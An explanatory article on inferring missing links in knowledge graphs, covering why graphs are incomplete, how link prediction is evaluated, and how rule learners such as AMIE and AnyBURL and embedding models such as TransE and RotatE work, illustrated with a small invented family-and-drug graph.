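# Inferring relationships that a knowledge graph does not state, and testing the inference

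## What a knowledge graph states and what it leaves out

A knowledge graph stores facts as a network. Its points are entities, such as people, towns, proteins and diseases, and its links are relations, such as parent_of or lives_in. Each link has a direction. A link and the two entities it connects form a triple, which researchers write as (head entity, relation, tail entity). In the triple (Ivo, lives_in, Torvel), the head is Ivo, a person, and the tail is Torvel, the town where Ivo lives.

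Researchers still disagree about the exact definition of a knowledge graph. *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) defines it broadly as a graph of data that serves to gather and convey knowledge of the real world, with entities as its nodes and relations as its edges. *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (Rossi, Firmani and colleagues, 2020) gives a formal definition that suits machine learning, in which a graph consists of a set of entities E, a set of relations R, and a set of facts G that is a subset of E × R × E. The phrase "knowledge graph" goes back to at least 1972, but it became common only after Google announced its Knowledge Graph in 2012. Well-known public examples include Wikidata, which volunteers edit; Freebase, an older general-purpose graph; and WordNet, a database of words and the relations between their meanings. Search engines, question-answering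 systems and researchers looking for new drugs all use such graphs.

Consider a small invented graph of seven triples:

- (Mara, parent_of, Ivo)
- (Ivo, parent_of, Lena)
- (Ivo, lives_in, Torvel)
- (Padrexol, inhibits, KR9)
- (Padrexol, treats, Harsen disease)
- (Zelorine, inhibits, KR9)
- (KR9, involved_in, Harsen disease)

Mara, Ivo and Lena are people. Padrexol and Zelorine are drugs, and KR9 is a protein that plays some part in Harsen disease.

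### Why graphs are incomplete

Real graphs are far larger than this and still miss most of what is true. Everyone has a birthplace, but Kronk (2026), in *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, examined the entries for 6.5 million people as they stood on 6 August 2026 and found no birthplace for 63.86% of them. Nickel, Murphy and colleagues (2015), in *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs*, cited a figure of 71% for the people in Freebase.

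*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) lists the causes of missing facts in knowledge graphs. The sources behind a graph have gaps, and some exist only on paper or behind search forms. Programs that extract facts from text miss many of them; the best systems at the time found about 75% of the relations in a popular test collection. Human editors have limited time. The survey also compares a real graph with an ideal graph that holds every true triple of its domain. Recall is the share of the ideal graph's triples that the real graph also holds. If Marie Curie won 37 awards and a graph lists two of them, its recall on her awards is 2/37, or 5.4%. Calculating recall this way requires knowing the true total, and some relations have no definite total. For example, Einstein played the violin, but it is unclear whether his walks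 count as a hobby.

The gaps are not random either. Kronk tested whether birthplaces were missing purely by chance and rejected that hypothesis. The analysis suggested that the gaps depend on other recorded features of a person, possibly including the number of Wikipedia articles about them and whether they were born after 1900. The facts a graph lacks may therefore differ systematically from those it holds, which complicates testing any method for filling the gaps.

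### Three kinds of unstated link

An unstated link is a triple that is or may be true but is absent from the graph. The example graph has many, and they are absent in different senses.

Mara is Lena's grandparent. The graph has no triple for this, but anyone who knows the word "grandparent" can infer it from the two parent_of triples. The rule is that if (x, parent_of, y) and (y, parent_of, z) hold, then (x, grandparent_of, z) holds. The two triples and the rule entail the conclusion, meaning that if they are true, it must be true. Hogan and colleagues point out that a computer does not already know such rules, so someone must write them down, usually in an ontology, a formal account of what the terms in a graph mean. An ontology can declare that parent_of is the inverse of child_of, that a relation such as "nearby" is symmetric, or that a chain of relations amounts to a single relation,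 as in the grandparent rule.

A likely rule can easily be mistaken for a definition. *Neural-Symbolic Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (2024), a survey, illustrates deduction with Alice, who works at XYZ Corp, a company in New York. A rule then gives the new fact that Alice works in New York. But Alice may work at a branch office elsewhere or from home in another state. The logic is valid, but the rule is only usually true, so the conclusion is no more reliable than the rule.

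Lena's home is one of these merely probable links. Her parent Ivo lives in Torvel, so Torvel is a good guess. The guess is close to certain if Lena is six but weak if she is forty, and the graph contains no ages. Support for such a link has to come from regularities elsewhere, such as how often parents and children in the rest of the graph share a town. This is inductive reasoning, from many cases to a general tendency. In an example from Nickel and colleagues, a model could predict a missing link between Obi-Wan Kenobi and *Star Wars* because the part of the graph around Obi-Wan resembles the part around Spock and *Star Trek*.

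Nobody yet knows whether Zelorine treats Harsen disease. A neighbour could settle where Lena lives, but settling this question would take laboratory work and clinical trials. The graph does state that Padrexol inhibits KR9 and treats the disease, and that Zelorine also inhibits KR9. This pattern is suggestive, but a drug can act on the right protein and still fail in patients. Many people want prediction because of links like this one. According to *Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Moon, Kang and Ko, 2026), people who work on drug discovery care more about new facts on rare diseases, little-studied genes and novel compounds than about further confirmation of famous ones, and their mistakes have worse consequences, such as side effects and wasted trials.

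### Open-world and closed-world readings

There are two basic ways to read an absent triple. Under the closed-world assumption, whatever the graph lacks is false, so Lena does not live in Torvel and Mara lives nowhere. Under the open-world assumption, an absent triple is unknown. The closed-world assumption suits a company's own database, where every employee and order has an entry. It gives absurd results for a graph like Wikidata, where it would imply that about 4.2 million of the people in Kronk's sample have no place of birth.

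The open-world reading also has a drawback, because a query can then never return the answer "no". Razniewski and colleagues give the example of a query for Nobel Peace Prize winners who are not US citizens. On a strict open-world reading, the correct result is an empty list, because any winner might have a US citizenship that is missing from the graph.

A common compromise is the partial completeness assumption. If a graph lists at least one tail for a given head and relation, one assumes the list is complete, and if it lists none, one assumes nothing. In the example graph, Torvel is then Ivo's only home, and Mara's home stays unknown. Razniewski and colleagues report that the assumption often holds in practice, and it works very well for relations like birthplace, which have only one answer. But Marie Curie held Polish, Russian and French citizenship, and in a graph that lists only the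 Polish one, the assumption would wrongly make the other two false.

### How researchers test link prediction

Link prediction, also called knowledge graph completion, is the task of filling in a triple with one end missing, such as (Lena, lives_in, ?). Researchers test a model by checking how high it ranks an answer they already know to be true. They cannot simply mark its yes-or-no answers because, under the open-world reading, they have no list of triples that are certainly false.

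1. The researchers split the triples of a graph into a training set, a validation set for tuning, and a test set that they hide from the model.
2. They turn each hidden triple (h, r, t) into two queries, (h, r, ?) and (?, r, t).
3. For each query the model gives every entity in the graph a plausibility score, and the researchers sort the entities by score.
4. They strike out of the sorted list every other answer that the graph already contains as a true one.
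5. They note the rank of the hidden answer and average over all queries.

The fourth step, filtering, removes other known correct answers from the ranking. Suppose the hidden triple is (Zelorine, inhibits, KR9) and the query is (?, inhibits, KR9). A model ranks Padrexol first and Zelorine second. Padrexol is also a correct answer, and its triple is in the training set, so the model has made no mistake, but Zelorine's raw rank is 2. Filtering removes Padrexol, and Zelorine's rank becomes 1. In general, the filtered rank is one plus the number of entities that score higher than the hidden answer and do not complete the query to form a triple in the training, validation or test set. *A survey of embedding models of entities and relationships* (2017) traces this protocol to work by Bordes and colleagues in 2013. Filtering does not remove correct answers that are missing from the graph, so a model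 that ranks one above the hidden answer still gets a worse score.

The ranking also needs a rule for ties. Rossi and colleagues note that if the hidden answer gets the best rank among entities with the same score, a model that gives every entity an identical score will look perfect. Giving the answer the average rank of the tied group prevents this.

Two measures then turn the ranks into a single number. The mean reciprocal rank, or MRR, is the average of 1/rank over all queries. Hits@k is the share of queries whose correct answer has rank k or better. Imagine that the invented graph is part of a much larger one, and that a model faces three queries. It places Torvel 1st for (Ivo, lives_in, ?), Harsen disease 4th for (Padrexol, treats, ?), and KR9 20th for (Zelorine, inhibits, ?). Then

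MRR = (1/1 + 1/4 + 1/20) / 3 = (1 + 0.25 + 0.05) / 3 = 0.433

and Hits@10 is 2/3, because two of the three ranks are 10 or better. MRR depends heavily on the top of the list. If the model moves KR9 up from 20th to 11th, MRR rises only to 0.447. If Torvel slips from 1st to 2nd, MRR falls to 0.267. Hits@10 stays at two thirds in both cases.

Which model scores better can depend on the measure. Moon and colleagues compare a model with ranks 1, 2 and 50 against one with ranks 2, 2 and 5. The first has the better MRR, 0.51 against 0.40, but the second has the better Hits@5, 1 against two thirds. Ranks also mean little without the number of candidates, since a rank of 20 is poor among 25 candidates but excellent among a million. This makes scores from different datasets hard to compare.

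An average over queries can also hide differences in how models perform on popular and rare entities. In most graphs, a few entities appear in a great many triples and the rest in only a few, so the popular ones weigh heavily in the test. Moon and colleagues broke down the results of RotatE and RNNLogic by the popularity of the test triples. Both models did much better on popular triples. RotatE beat RNNLogic at most levels of popularity, but RNNLogic still scored higher overall. Someone who wants predictions about rare diseases would therefore choose the wrong model by relying on the overall score.

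A more basic limit is that every hidden triple is a fact somebody has already recorded. If the real gaps are not random, as the birthplace data suggest, success at predicting hidden triples is only indirect evidence about missing ones. That evidence is weaker still for a link like Zelorine's, which has no recorded answer to hide.

In the standard, transductive test, the model has seen every entity during training and only some of the links are new. The inductive setting is harder. *Towards Better Benchmark Datasets for Inductive Knowledge Graph Completion* (Shomer, Revolinsky and Tang, 2024) describes it as training on one graph and testing on another that has new entities, new relations, or both. A model might train on Mara's family and then be tested on a family in a different town. At test time, it receives the stated triples about the new family and has to predict the hidden ones from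 those.

### Three explanations of a correct prediction

Now suppose the full graph did contain (Lena, lives_in, Torvel), a researcher hid this triple, and a model ranked Torvel first among several thousand towns. The prediction is correct, but the model could have produced it in three quite different ways.

The model may have inferred the link from the graph. The training set still contains the triples stating that Ivo is Lena's parent and that Ivo lives in Torvel. Together they form a supporting path, the stated triples from which the unstated link can follow. Most people mean this kind of inference when they say that a model reasons over a graph.

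The link may also have been in the model's training data. A language model's training text could include a newspaper item about Lena of Torvel, and a model pretrained on several graphs could have seen the same triple in one of them. Such overlap is common. *SEMMA* (2025) examined ULTRA, a model that trains on a collection of graphs and makes predictions on others. Of the 54 datasets in ULTRA's evaluation, 30 had at least one triple from their test graph in the pretraining data. Some of that overlap is indirect, meaning that the shared triple is only background for the query. In direct overlap, the pretraining data contains the hidden answer itself. *DuetGraph* (2025) looked at SimKGC and MoCoKGC, two systems that build on the language model BERT and score unusually well on WN18RR, a test set from WordNet. It took the words in each entity's description that BERT found hardest to predict and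 tested whether BERT still gave them suspiciously high probability. By that standard, over 70% of the descriptions had probably been in BERT's training text. This is weaker evidence than the ULTRA result, because BERT could have seen a word's description without seeing its link to another word, and the method only estimates what was in the training text.

Or the model may have used a shortcut, a feature of the dataset that predicts answers without evidence for the particular link. If most people in the graph live in Torvel, then "Torvel" is a good answer for anybody, and a model could give it for Lena without using her family links. Shomer and colleagues found a shortcut in the inductive datasets by ranking candidates with Personalized PageRank, a score that needs no training. The score is based on a random walker who starts at the known entity, follows links at random and occasionally jumps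 back to the start. Entities where the walker is more likely to end up score higher. Because the score ignores relations, it ranks the candidates for (Ivo, parent_of, ?) and (Ivo, lives_in, ?) in the same order, even though the first asks for a person and the second for a place. It still came within 25 to 29% of the best trained models on average, and on some datasets it matched or beat them.

The cause was that researchers had built the datasets by cutting smaller graphs out of larger ones. This pushed wrong candidates further from the known entity while the right answers stayed close, so distance alone revealed much of the answer. The score reaches a Hits@10 of 2.7% on FB15k-237, a sample of Freebase, but averages 42.7% on four inductive datasets cut from that same graph. Across 25 datasets, the gap in distance between right and wrong answers correlated at 0.87 with the score's Hits@10.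 Closeness is evidence that two entities are connected, but very little evidence of how. A related fault, test leakage, occurs when the training data reveal test answers in a way that real use would not. For example, the hidden triple may be (Ivo, parent_of, Lena) while (Lena, child_of, Ivo) stays in the training set.

In all three cases Torvel has rank 1 and adds 1 to the sum behind MRR. MRR and Hits@k are computed only from ranks, so they cannot distinguish the three explanations, and a larger test set only makes the scores more precise. To separate the explanations, a researcher has to change something and measure again. If Ivo's address is removed from the graph, a model that inferred Lena's home from it should lose the answer, while a model that had memorised the link or was relying on Torvel's popularity should keep it. A further query, such as one about a person whose name occurs nowhere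 in the training data, can then separate those two, because a model relying on popularity will still answer Torvel, while a model relying on memory will have no link to recall.

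## Inferring links with logical rules

A computer can use if-then rules to infer that Mara is Lena's grandparent and that Lena probably lives in Torvel. People declare the first rule, which follows from the meaning of "grandparent". A program has to find the second by counting cases in a graph, and that rule deserves less trust because it only describes how families usually live.

### Rules that people declare

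The World Wide Web Consortium publishes two standard languages for declaring rules about a graph. RDF Schema (RDFS), the simpler one, lets maintainers declare that one relation implies another (mother_of implies parent_of), that one class is a subclass of another (every protein is a molecule), or that anything at one end of a relation belongs to a certain class (anything a drug treats is a disease). OWL, the Web Ontology Language, adds inverse, symmetric, transitive and chained relations, and relations that allow only one value.

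A program called a reasoner applies the declarations to the stated triples, adds the triples that follow, and repeats this on the enlarged graph until a round adds nothing new. Suppose the maintainers of the small example graph declare that parent_of followed by parent_of implies grandparent_of, and that grandchild_of is the inverse of grandparent_of. The first round adds (Mara, grandparent_of, Lena). The second uses that triple to add (Lena, grandchild_of, Mara). The third adds nothing, so the reasoner stops.

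Every added triple is true if the stated triples and the declarations are true. If an editor also enters (Lena, parent_of, Ivo) by mistake, the reasoner will infer that Ivo is his own grandparent. Such declarations also do not automatically check the data. If someone enters (Padrexol, treats, Torvel), an RDFS reasoner reports no error and infers that Torvel is a disease.

Deduction fills few gaps because it needs rules without exceptions, and nobody can write such rules for where people live or which drugs work. Many of the facts a reasoner adds restate existing ones in another form, such as the inverse. Rules for inferring where Lena lives or how Zelorine affects Harsen disease have to come from data.

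### Scoring a rule that has exceptions

Programs that learn rules usually look only for Horn rules, because, as *Machine Knowledge* (2020) explains, the search becomes intractable if any logical formula is allowed. A Horn rule has one or more conditions joined by "and", and a single conclusion:

B₁ ∧ B₂ ∧ … ∧ Bₙ ⇒ (x, r, y)

Each B is a triple with variables in place of some or all of its entities. The conditions together form the body. The conclusion's usual name is the head of the rule, which has nothing to do with the head entity of a triple. Here is a rule that places children in their parent's town:

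(p, parent_of, x) ∧ (p, lives_in, y) ⇒ (x, lives_in, y)

Suppose a larger graph contains 50 pairs of a child x and a town y that satisfy the body. For 40 of them the graph also states that the child lives in that town. Four children have some other town as their stated home, and six have no stated home at all. The graph holds 200 lives_in triples in total. Rule learners then calculate four numbers:

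- Support is the number of pairs for which the body holds and the graph states the conclusion: 40.
- Head coverage is support divided by the number of stated triples with the conclusion's relation: 40/200 = 0.20.
- Confidence is support divided by the number of pairs for which the body holds: 40/50 = 0.80.
- PCA confidence is support divided by the number of pairs for which the body holds and x has at least one stated value for the relation: 40/44 = 0.91.

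PCA stands for the partial completeness assumption. Ordinary confidence takes a closed-world view and counts the six children without an address as errors. PCA confidence leaves them out and counts only the four children with a different address. Galárraga, Teflioudi and colleagues introduced this measure in *AMIE* (2013), named after their rule learner, because an absent fact cannot serve as a counterexample under the open-world assumption. A woman may have several children, but each child has one birth mother, so it is safer to assume that the graph lists all of a child's mothers than all of a mother's children. *On the Effectiveness of Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2022) therefore defines PCA confidence by applying the assumption to whichever end of a relation has fewer values.

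According to *Neurosymbolic Methods for Rule Mining* (2024), PCA confidence ranked the rules that made good new predictions on YAGO2, a general-purpose graph, higher than ordinary confidence did. Even so, only 30 to 40% of the predictions from AMIE's rules were correct.

PCA confidence can also be high because the graph has little data. One rule for the seven-triple example graph is that a drug treats a disease if it inhibits a protein involved in that disease. The rule's body holds for Padrexol and Zelorine, but the graph states the conclusion only for Padrexol, so confidence is 1/2. The PCA calculation excludes Zelorine because the graph lists no disease that Zelorine treats, so PCA confidence is 1/1, based on one example.

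*SLogic* (2025), which presents a newer rule learner, deals with small counts by replacing the confidence p with the lower end of its 95% Wilson interval, a standard estimate of how low the true rate could plausibly be after n matches:

W = (p + z²/2n − z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

One success in one match then scores 0.21, while 40 successes in 50 score 0.67.

### How AMIE and AnyBURL find rules

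AMIE works from the general to the specific. To find rules about where people live, it proceeds as follows:

1. It starts with an empty body and the conclusion (x, lives_in, y).
2. It makes new rules by adding one condition in every possible way. The condition may bring in a new variable, as (p, parent_of, x) does, or a named entity, or it may connect two variables that the rule already has, as (p, lives_in, y) then does.
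3. It discards any new rule whose head coverage is below a threshold, 0.01 in the original version.
4. It outputs a rule if every variable occurs at least twice and the confidence is higher than that of the rule it grew from. It then tries to extend the surviving rules further.

Step 3 avoids most of the work without losing any rule above the support threshold. Adding a condition can never raise a rule's support, so extending a rule that has too little support cannot give it enough. *Fast and Exact Rule Mining with AMIE 3* reports that AMIE 3 calculates exact support and confidence on large graphs within minutes, more than 15 times faster than the best earlier systems.

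AnyBURL generalises from individual facts. *Reinforced Anytime Bottom Up Rule Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Meilicke, Chekol and colleagues, 2020) describes how it picks a stated triple and takes a random walk from one of its ends. Starting from (Padrexol, treats, Harsen disease), a walk might go from Padrexol to KR9 and on to Harsen disease. This path connects both ends of the triple, so AnyBURL can replace all three entities with variables and obtain the drug rule above. A walk that stops at KR9 gives rules that keep some of the names. One such rule is that any drug that inhibits KR9 treats Harsen disease, and a much looser one is that any drug that inhibits anything treats the disease. AnyBURL then estimates each rule's confidence by sampling matches in the training graph.

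Rules that name specific entities can be useful alongside a more general rule. Meilicke and colleagues give the example of a general rule that people speak the official language of the country where they live, with an invented confidence of 0.8. The narrower rule that people who live in Germany speak German might have a confidence of 0.95, and it still applies if the graph does not list Germany's official language.

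The user decides how long AnyBURL runs. Meilicke and colleagues used reinforcement learning to give more processors to the kinds of path that had recently produced the most valuable rules. On YAGO3-10, a graph of people, places and organisations, this gave a Hits@10 of 68.4% after 500 seconds, about the same as random allocation reached after 1,000 seconds.

They also found that counting can overrate a rule. Take the rule that x is married to y if x has a son, b has the same son, and y is b's spouse. The rule allows x and b to be the same person, and in those matches it merely repeats that x's spouse is married to x. That is almost always right, so it raises the rule's confidence. When x and b are different people, b is the boy's other parent, and the rule predicts that x is married either to x or to somebody else who is married to b. The remedy, called object identity, requires different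 variables to stand for different entities. On WN18, the predecessor of WN18RR, Meilicke and colleagues first learned 2,004 rules with a support of at least 100 and a confidence of at least 0.5. When they recounted under object identity, only 215 remained, and Hits@1 rose from 73.9% to 93.8%.

### Combining several rules into one ranking

Several rules often predict the same link, but a ranking needs one score per candidate. *On the Aggregation of Rules for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Betz, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three rules for predicting who works for a company. A person may work for the company if they interned there (confidence 0.64), studied where it is located (0.44), or attended a university that cooperates with it (0.41). All three rules predict that Anna works for Google, but only the last two predict that Lisa does.

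The simplest method, max aggregation, takes the best rule's confidence, so Anna scores 0.64 and Lisa 0.44. Noisy-or assumes the rules are independent and calculates the chance that at least one is right. Anna then scores 1 − (0.36 × 0.56 × 0.59) = 0.88, and Lisa 0.67. Betz and colleagues proved that max aggregation also gives a correct probability if the rules overlap as much as their confidences allow. The 0.64 rule is then right whenever the 0.44 rule is, so the weaker rule adds nothing. Real rules lie somewhere between these two cases. For example, universities tend to cooperate with nearby companies, so noisy-or partly counts the same evidence twice when it combines the last two rules.

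The choice of aggregation method has a large effect on accuracy. Betz and colleagues applied one set of AnyBURL rules to YAGO3-10 and got an MRR of 0.456 with noisy-or and 0.477 with max aggregation. A variant called max+, which breaks ties by comparing the second-best rules, then the third-best and so on, reached 0.566. Noisy-or over only the few best rules, with their number tuned for each relation, reached 0.568. More elaborate methods improved little on this. One that learns to group similar rules reached 0.357 on FB15k-237, against 0.349 for the tuned noisy-or, but took about 24 hours instead of 14 minutes.

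### Results on standard benchmarks

Rule learners scored very high on the first benchmarks, FB15k and WN18, because these stated most facts in both directions, so one rule about inverse relations could answer most queries. The newer FB15k-237 and WN18RR leave out these duplicates. In *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods*, Akrami, Saeef and colleagues (2020) found that the MRR of the rule learner AMIE fell from 0.797 on FB15k to 0.308 on FB15k-237, and from 0.94 on WN18 to 0.357 on WN18RR. Embedding models, which represent entities and relations as vectors, also lost much of their accuracy.

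The table gives MRR on the standard splits of the newer benchmarks. ComplEx and RotatE are embedding models, and their scores are those Meilicke and colleagues list for comparison. Eiter, Soldà and Xia (2026), in *Post-Pruning vs. Early Stopping*, ran AnyBURL for one hour and counted only the first 100 ranks, which lowers MRR very slightly.

| Method | FB15k-237 | WN18RR | YAGO3-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
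| ComplEx | 0.349 | 0.458 | 0.576 |
| RotatE | 0.336 | 0.475 | 0.498 |
| AnyBURL (Meilicke and colleagues) | 0.345 | 0.488 | 0.556 |
| AnyBURL, tuned noisy-or (Betz and colleagues) | 0.349 | 0.499 | 0.568 |
| AMIE 3, tuned noisy-or (Betz and colleagues) | 0.292 | 0.450 | 0.479 |
| *SLogic* | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| AnyBURL (Eiter and colleagues) | 0.332 | 0.496 | 0.566 |

AnyBURL scores about the same as the two embedding models on FB15k-237, higher than both on WN18RR, and between them on YAGO3-10. Its 2020 score on FB15k-237 is partly due to how the benchmark was built, because its creators removed test triples that join two entities already linked in training. Meilicke and colleagues blocked AnyBURL from predicting such triples and gained about 2%, which would not carry over to a real graph.

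Recent rule learners have not clearly outperformed AnyBURL. *SLogic* chooses rules based on the part of the graph around the query entity, but it does not include AnyBURL in its comparison, and AnyBURL's scores on these three datasets are as good or better. *GLIDR* (2025) describes a system that learns rules by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. The system did very well on small graphs, but on FB15k-237 it scored barely higher than Neural-LP, an older system of the same type.

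Rule learners give a score of zero to every entity that no rule predicts, and the resulting ties distort some published results. NCRL, a neural rule learner, had a reported MRR of 0.67 on WN18RR, far above everything in the table. *SLogic* reports that NCRL's MRR drops to 0.27 when the correct answer gets the average rank of its tied group instead of the best rank.

*Generating Graph-Like Logical Rules for Knowledge Graph Reasoning via Diffusion Models* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also compared rule learners with graph neural networks, which pass information along a graph's links. NBFNet, one such network, scored higher than AnyBURL on WN18RR (0.539 to 0.412), but AnyBURL scored higher on FB15k-237 (0.413 to 0.392) and YAGO3-10 (0.461 to 0.368). These figures can't be compared with those in the table, because Cheng and colleagues made their own random splits and tested only tail prediction.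 Randomly splitting FB15k-237 probably also puts back the kind of test triple that the dataset's creators had removed, which would help rules.

### Where rules fail

A rule can have misleadingly high confidence, and a large graph can produce millions of rules with which this might happen. Betz and colleagues mention about five million AnyBURL rules for FB15k-237. Wilson scores and object identity remove some accidental cases, but neither corrects for a pattern that holds in the stated triples and not in the missing ones. If editors mostly record addresses for children who still live with their parents, the 0.91 above will be too high for everyone else.

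Other rules are valid but too broad. On FB15k-237, *SLogic* gave its highest scores to rules that each predicted hundreds of entities, and penalizing such rules improved its results by 7%. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a rule that people were born in the country where they work, which gives several answers for anyone who has worked in several countries. Requiring that the person also graduated from the same institution narrows the list, but the rule is then no longer a simple chain, and there are many more such rules to search. With 237 relations and three conditions, there are about 13 million possible chains, while Cheng and colleagues estimate roughly 360 million rules of any shape.

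Often, no reliable rule applies in sparse parts of a graph. Eiter and colleagues kept only the 1% of AnyBURL's rules with the highest PCA confidence. On WN18RR, these rules produced the correct answer for 6.2% of test queries, with an MRR of 0.931 on those queries. The 1% with the highest support produced it for 71.9% of queries, with an MRR of 0.672 on those. Across all queries, the high-support rules had an MRR of 0.483, compared with 0.058 for the high-confidence rules. A curator who wants to add only safe links might still prefer the high-confidence rules.

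The number of possible paths grows so fast with length that Meilicke and colleagues limited rules made from closed paths to three conditions, or five on the WordNet data. These rules miss links whose only support is a longer path or evidence that the graph does not record.

### The evidence behind a prediction

A rule predicts a link from specific stated triples, which anyone can look up. If AnyBURL ranks Torvel first for Lena, the user can see that it applied the rule about parents and used Ivo's address as evidence. Deleting that address stops the rule from applying. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used this property in *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?* to build a benchmark for language models. Its questions ask for deleted facts that AMIE 3's rules can recover.

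Shortcuts are also easier to spot in rules than in embedding models. Eiter and colleagues note that AnyBURL learns some rules with no conditions, which predict the same entity for every query about a relation. An example would be "everyone lives in Torvel." An embedding model can learn the same shortcut, but nobody can find it by reading the model's parameters.

This openness has practical limits, because nobody can read five million rules, and a noisy-or score may combine many of them. Betz and colleagues point out that rules extracted from a neural rule learner may not derive the same facts as the model, which makes them less dependable as explanations.

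## Inferring links with learned vectors

An embedding model represents each entity and each relation by a vector of perhaps several hundred numbers, called its embedding. A formula turns the three vectors of a triple into a score for how plausible the triple is. If the model ranks Lena first among Mara's possible grandchildren, it does so because her triple has the highest score, and the model contains no readable rules that would explain that score.

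### Training on corrupted triples

The numbers start out random, and a training program adjusts them until stated triples score higher than false ones. A graph contains no triples marked as false, so the program makes its own by corrupting stated triples:

1. It takes a stated triple, such as (Ivo, lives_in, Torvel).
2. It replaces the head or the tail with a random entity and gets, say, (Ivo, lives_in, KR9).
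3. It scores both triples with the current vectors.
4. It calculates a loss, a number that is high if the corrupted triple scores above the stated one or too close below it.
5. It shifts the vectors slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

A simple loss is max(0, λ + f(corrupted) − f(stated)), where f is the score and λ is a margin the researchers choose. With a margin of 1, scores of −0.5 for the stated triple and −0.8 for the corrupted one give a loss of 0.7, so training adjusts the vectors. If the corrupted triple's score drops to −1.5 while the stated triple's stays at −0.5, the loss is zero and the pair no longer affects the vectors. After many passes over the graph, the model can score any triple made of known entities and relations, including triples it has never seen, so it can rank the candidate answers to a query.

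Some corrupted triples are true. If the program replaces Padrexol with Zelorine in (Padrexol, treats, Harsen disease), and Zelorine also treats the disease, it trains the model to give a low score to a link a drug researcher might be looking for. Ali, Berrendorf and colleagues (2020) note in *Bringing Light Into the Dark* that such cases are rare, because most random triples are false. Bernoulli sampling, a common refinement, makes them rarer. For a relation like mother_of, where one head can have several tails, it mostly replaces the head, because another woman chosen at random is very unlikely to be the child's mother.

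Another refinement, used in *RotatE* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2019), gives more weight to the corrupted triples that the model currently scores highly, because a model soon learns nothing more from obviously false ones, such as a person living in a protein. In a small TransE model, this raised MRR on FB15k-237 from 0.242 to 0.298. But a good model also gives high scores to true links that the graph lacks. When one of these turns up among the corrupted triples, it gets extra weight as a false example, which probably makes the error more harmful.

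### Five scoring formulas

Embedding models differ mainly in their scoring formulas. In the table, h, r and t are the vectors of the head, relation and tail, d is the number of entries in a vector, and ‖x‖ is the length of x.

| Model | Year | What a relation is | Score f(h, r, t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RESCAL | 2011 | a d × d matrix W | hᵀWt = Σᵢⱼ hᵢ Wᵢⱼ tⱼ |
| TransE | 2013 | a shift | −‖h + r − t‖ |
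| DistMult | 2014 | a weight for each entry | Σᵢ hᵢ rᵢ tᵢ |
| ComplEx | 2016 | a complex weight for each entry | Re(Σᵢ hᵢ rᵢ t̄ᵢ) |
| RotatE | 2019 | a rotation of each entry | −‖h ∘ r − t‖, with every \|rᵢ\| = 1 |

TransE represents each relation as a vector. If a triple is true, adding the relation's vector to the head's vector should give the tail's vector. The closer the sum is to the tail's vector, the higher the score, up to a maximum of 0.

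RESCAL, DistMult and ComplEx multiply instead. RESCAL has a separate weight for every pairing of a head entry with a tail entry, which makes it flexible but large. With 500 entries per entity, each relation needs 250,000 numbers. DistMult keeps only the weights that pair a head entry with the tail entry in the same position, so each relation needs 500. ComplEx has the same form as DistMult but uses complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. In its formula, Re means taking only the real part of the total, and the bar over t means flipping the sign of the imaginary part of each entry in t.

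RotatE also uses vectors of complex numbers, which you can picture as points in a plane. Each entry of the relation rotates the corresponding point of the head around the origin by a fixed angle, and the result should land on the matching point of the tail. The symbol ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

### Grandparents in TransE

Suppose a two-dimensional TransE model has the vector v = (2, 1) for parent_of and places Mara at (0, 0). The triple (Mara, parent_of, Ivo) scores best if Ivo is at (2, 1). With Ivo there, (Ivo, parent_of, Lena) scores best if Lena is at (4, 2), so the step from Mara to Lena is 2v.

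The small example graph has no grandparent_of triples, so it cannot supply a vector for that relation. But suppose a larger graph states that Oskar is the parent of Petra, Petra is the parent of Timo, and Oskar is the grandparent of Timo. The two parent_of triples place Timo at Oskar + 2v, so the grandparent_of triple scores best if the vector for grandparent_of is 2v, or (4, 2).

For the query (Mara, grandparent_of, ?), the model then ranks entities by their distance from (0, 0) + (4, 2). Lena lies exactly there and scores 0, while Ivo lies √5 away and scores −2.24. The model has inferred an unstated link from its supporting path, but the rule is encoded only in the fact that one relation's vector is twice another's.

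### What the formulas can and cannot represent

TransE fails on symmetric relations. If Mara is married to Oskar, then Oskar is married to Mara, so the vector r for married_to has to satisfy both Mara + r = Oskar and Oskar + r = Mara. Adding the two equations gives 2r = 0, so r is zero and Mara and Oskar have the same vector.

It also works poorly when a query has several answers. If Ivo has a second child, Nils, then Ivo + v should equal both Lena and Nils, which puts the siblings at the same point. The likely rule that children live in their parent's town causes a worse conflict. If Ivo and Lena both live in Torvel, the same step has to lead from each of them to Torvel, so they must be at the same point. But the parent_of step v also has to lead from Ivo to Lena, so v would have to be zero. Training produces a compromise that fits some of these triples badly.

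DistMult has the opposite weakness. Swapping h and t does not change the product hᵢ rᵢ tᵢ, so the model gives (Mara, parent_of, Ivo) and (Ivo, parent_of, Mara) the same score. Sun and colleagues explain why this often does little harm. On FB15k, DistMult gives (Obama, nationality, USA) and (USA, nationality, Obama) the same score, but no test query asks for the nationality of a country. On WN18, where nearly all entities are of one type, DistMult's published MRR was 0.797, against 0.941 for ComplEx.

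The flipped sign in ComplEx removes this weakness. For example, if each vector has a single entry, with h = 1, r = i and t = i, then (h, r, t) scores 1 · i · (−i) = 1, while (t, r, h) scores i · i · 1 = −1.

RotatE can represent all of the patterns so far except queries with several answers. Following one relation after another adds their angles, so if parent_of is a turn of 40°, grandparent_of is a turn of 80° and child_of is a turn of −40°. A symmetric relation turns each entry by 0° or 180°, because applying it twice must lead back to the start. With 180° turns, married people can have different vectors. The next table shows which relation patterns each formula can represent.

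| Model | Symmetry (married_to) | Antisymmetry (parent_of) | Inversion (parent_of, child_of) | Composition (grandparent_of) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RESCAL | yes | yes | yes | not guaranteed |
| DistMult | yes | no | no | no |
| ComplEx | yes | yes | yes | no |
| RotatE | yes | yes | yes | yes |

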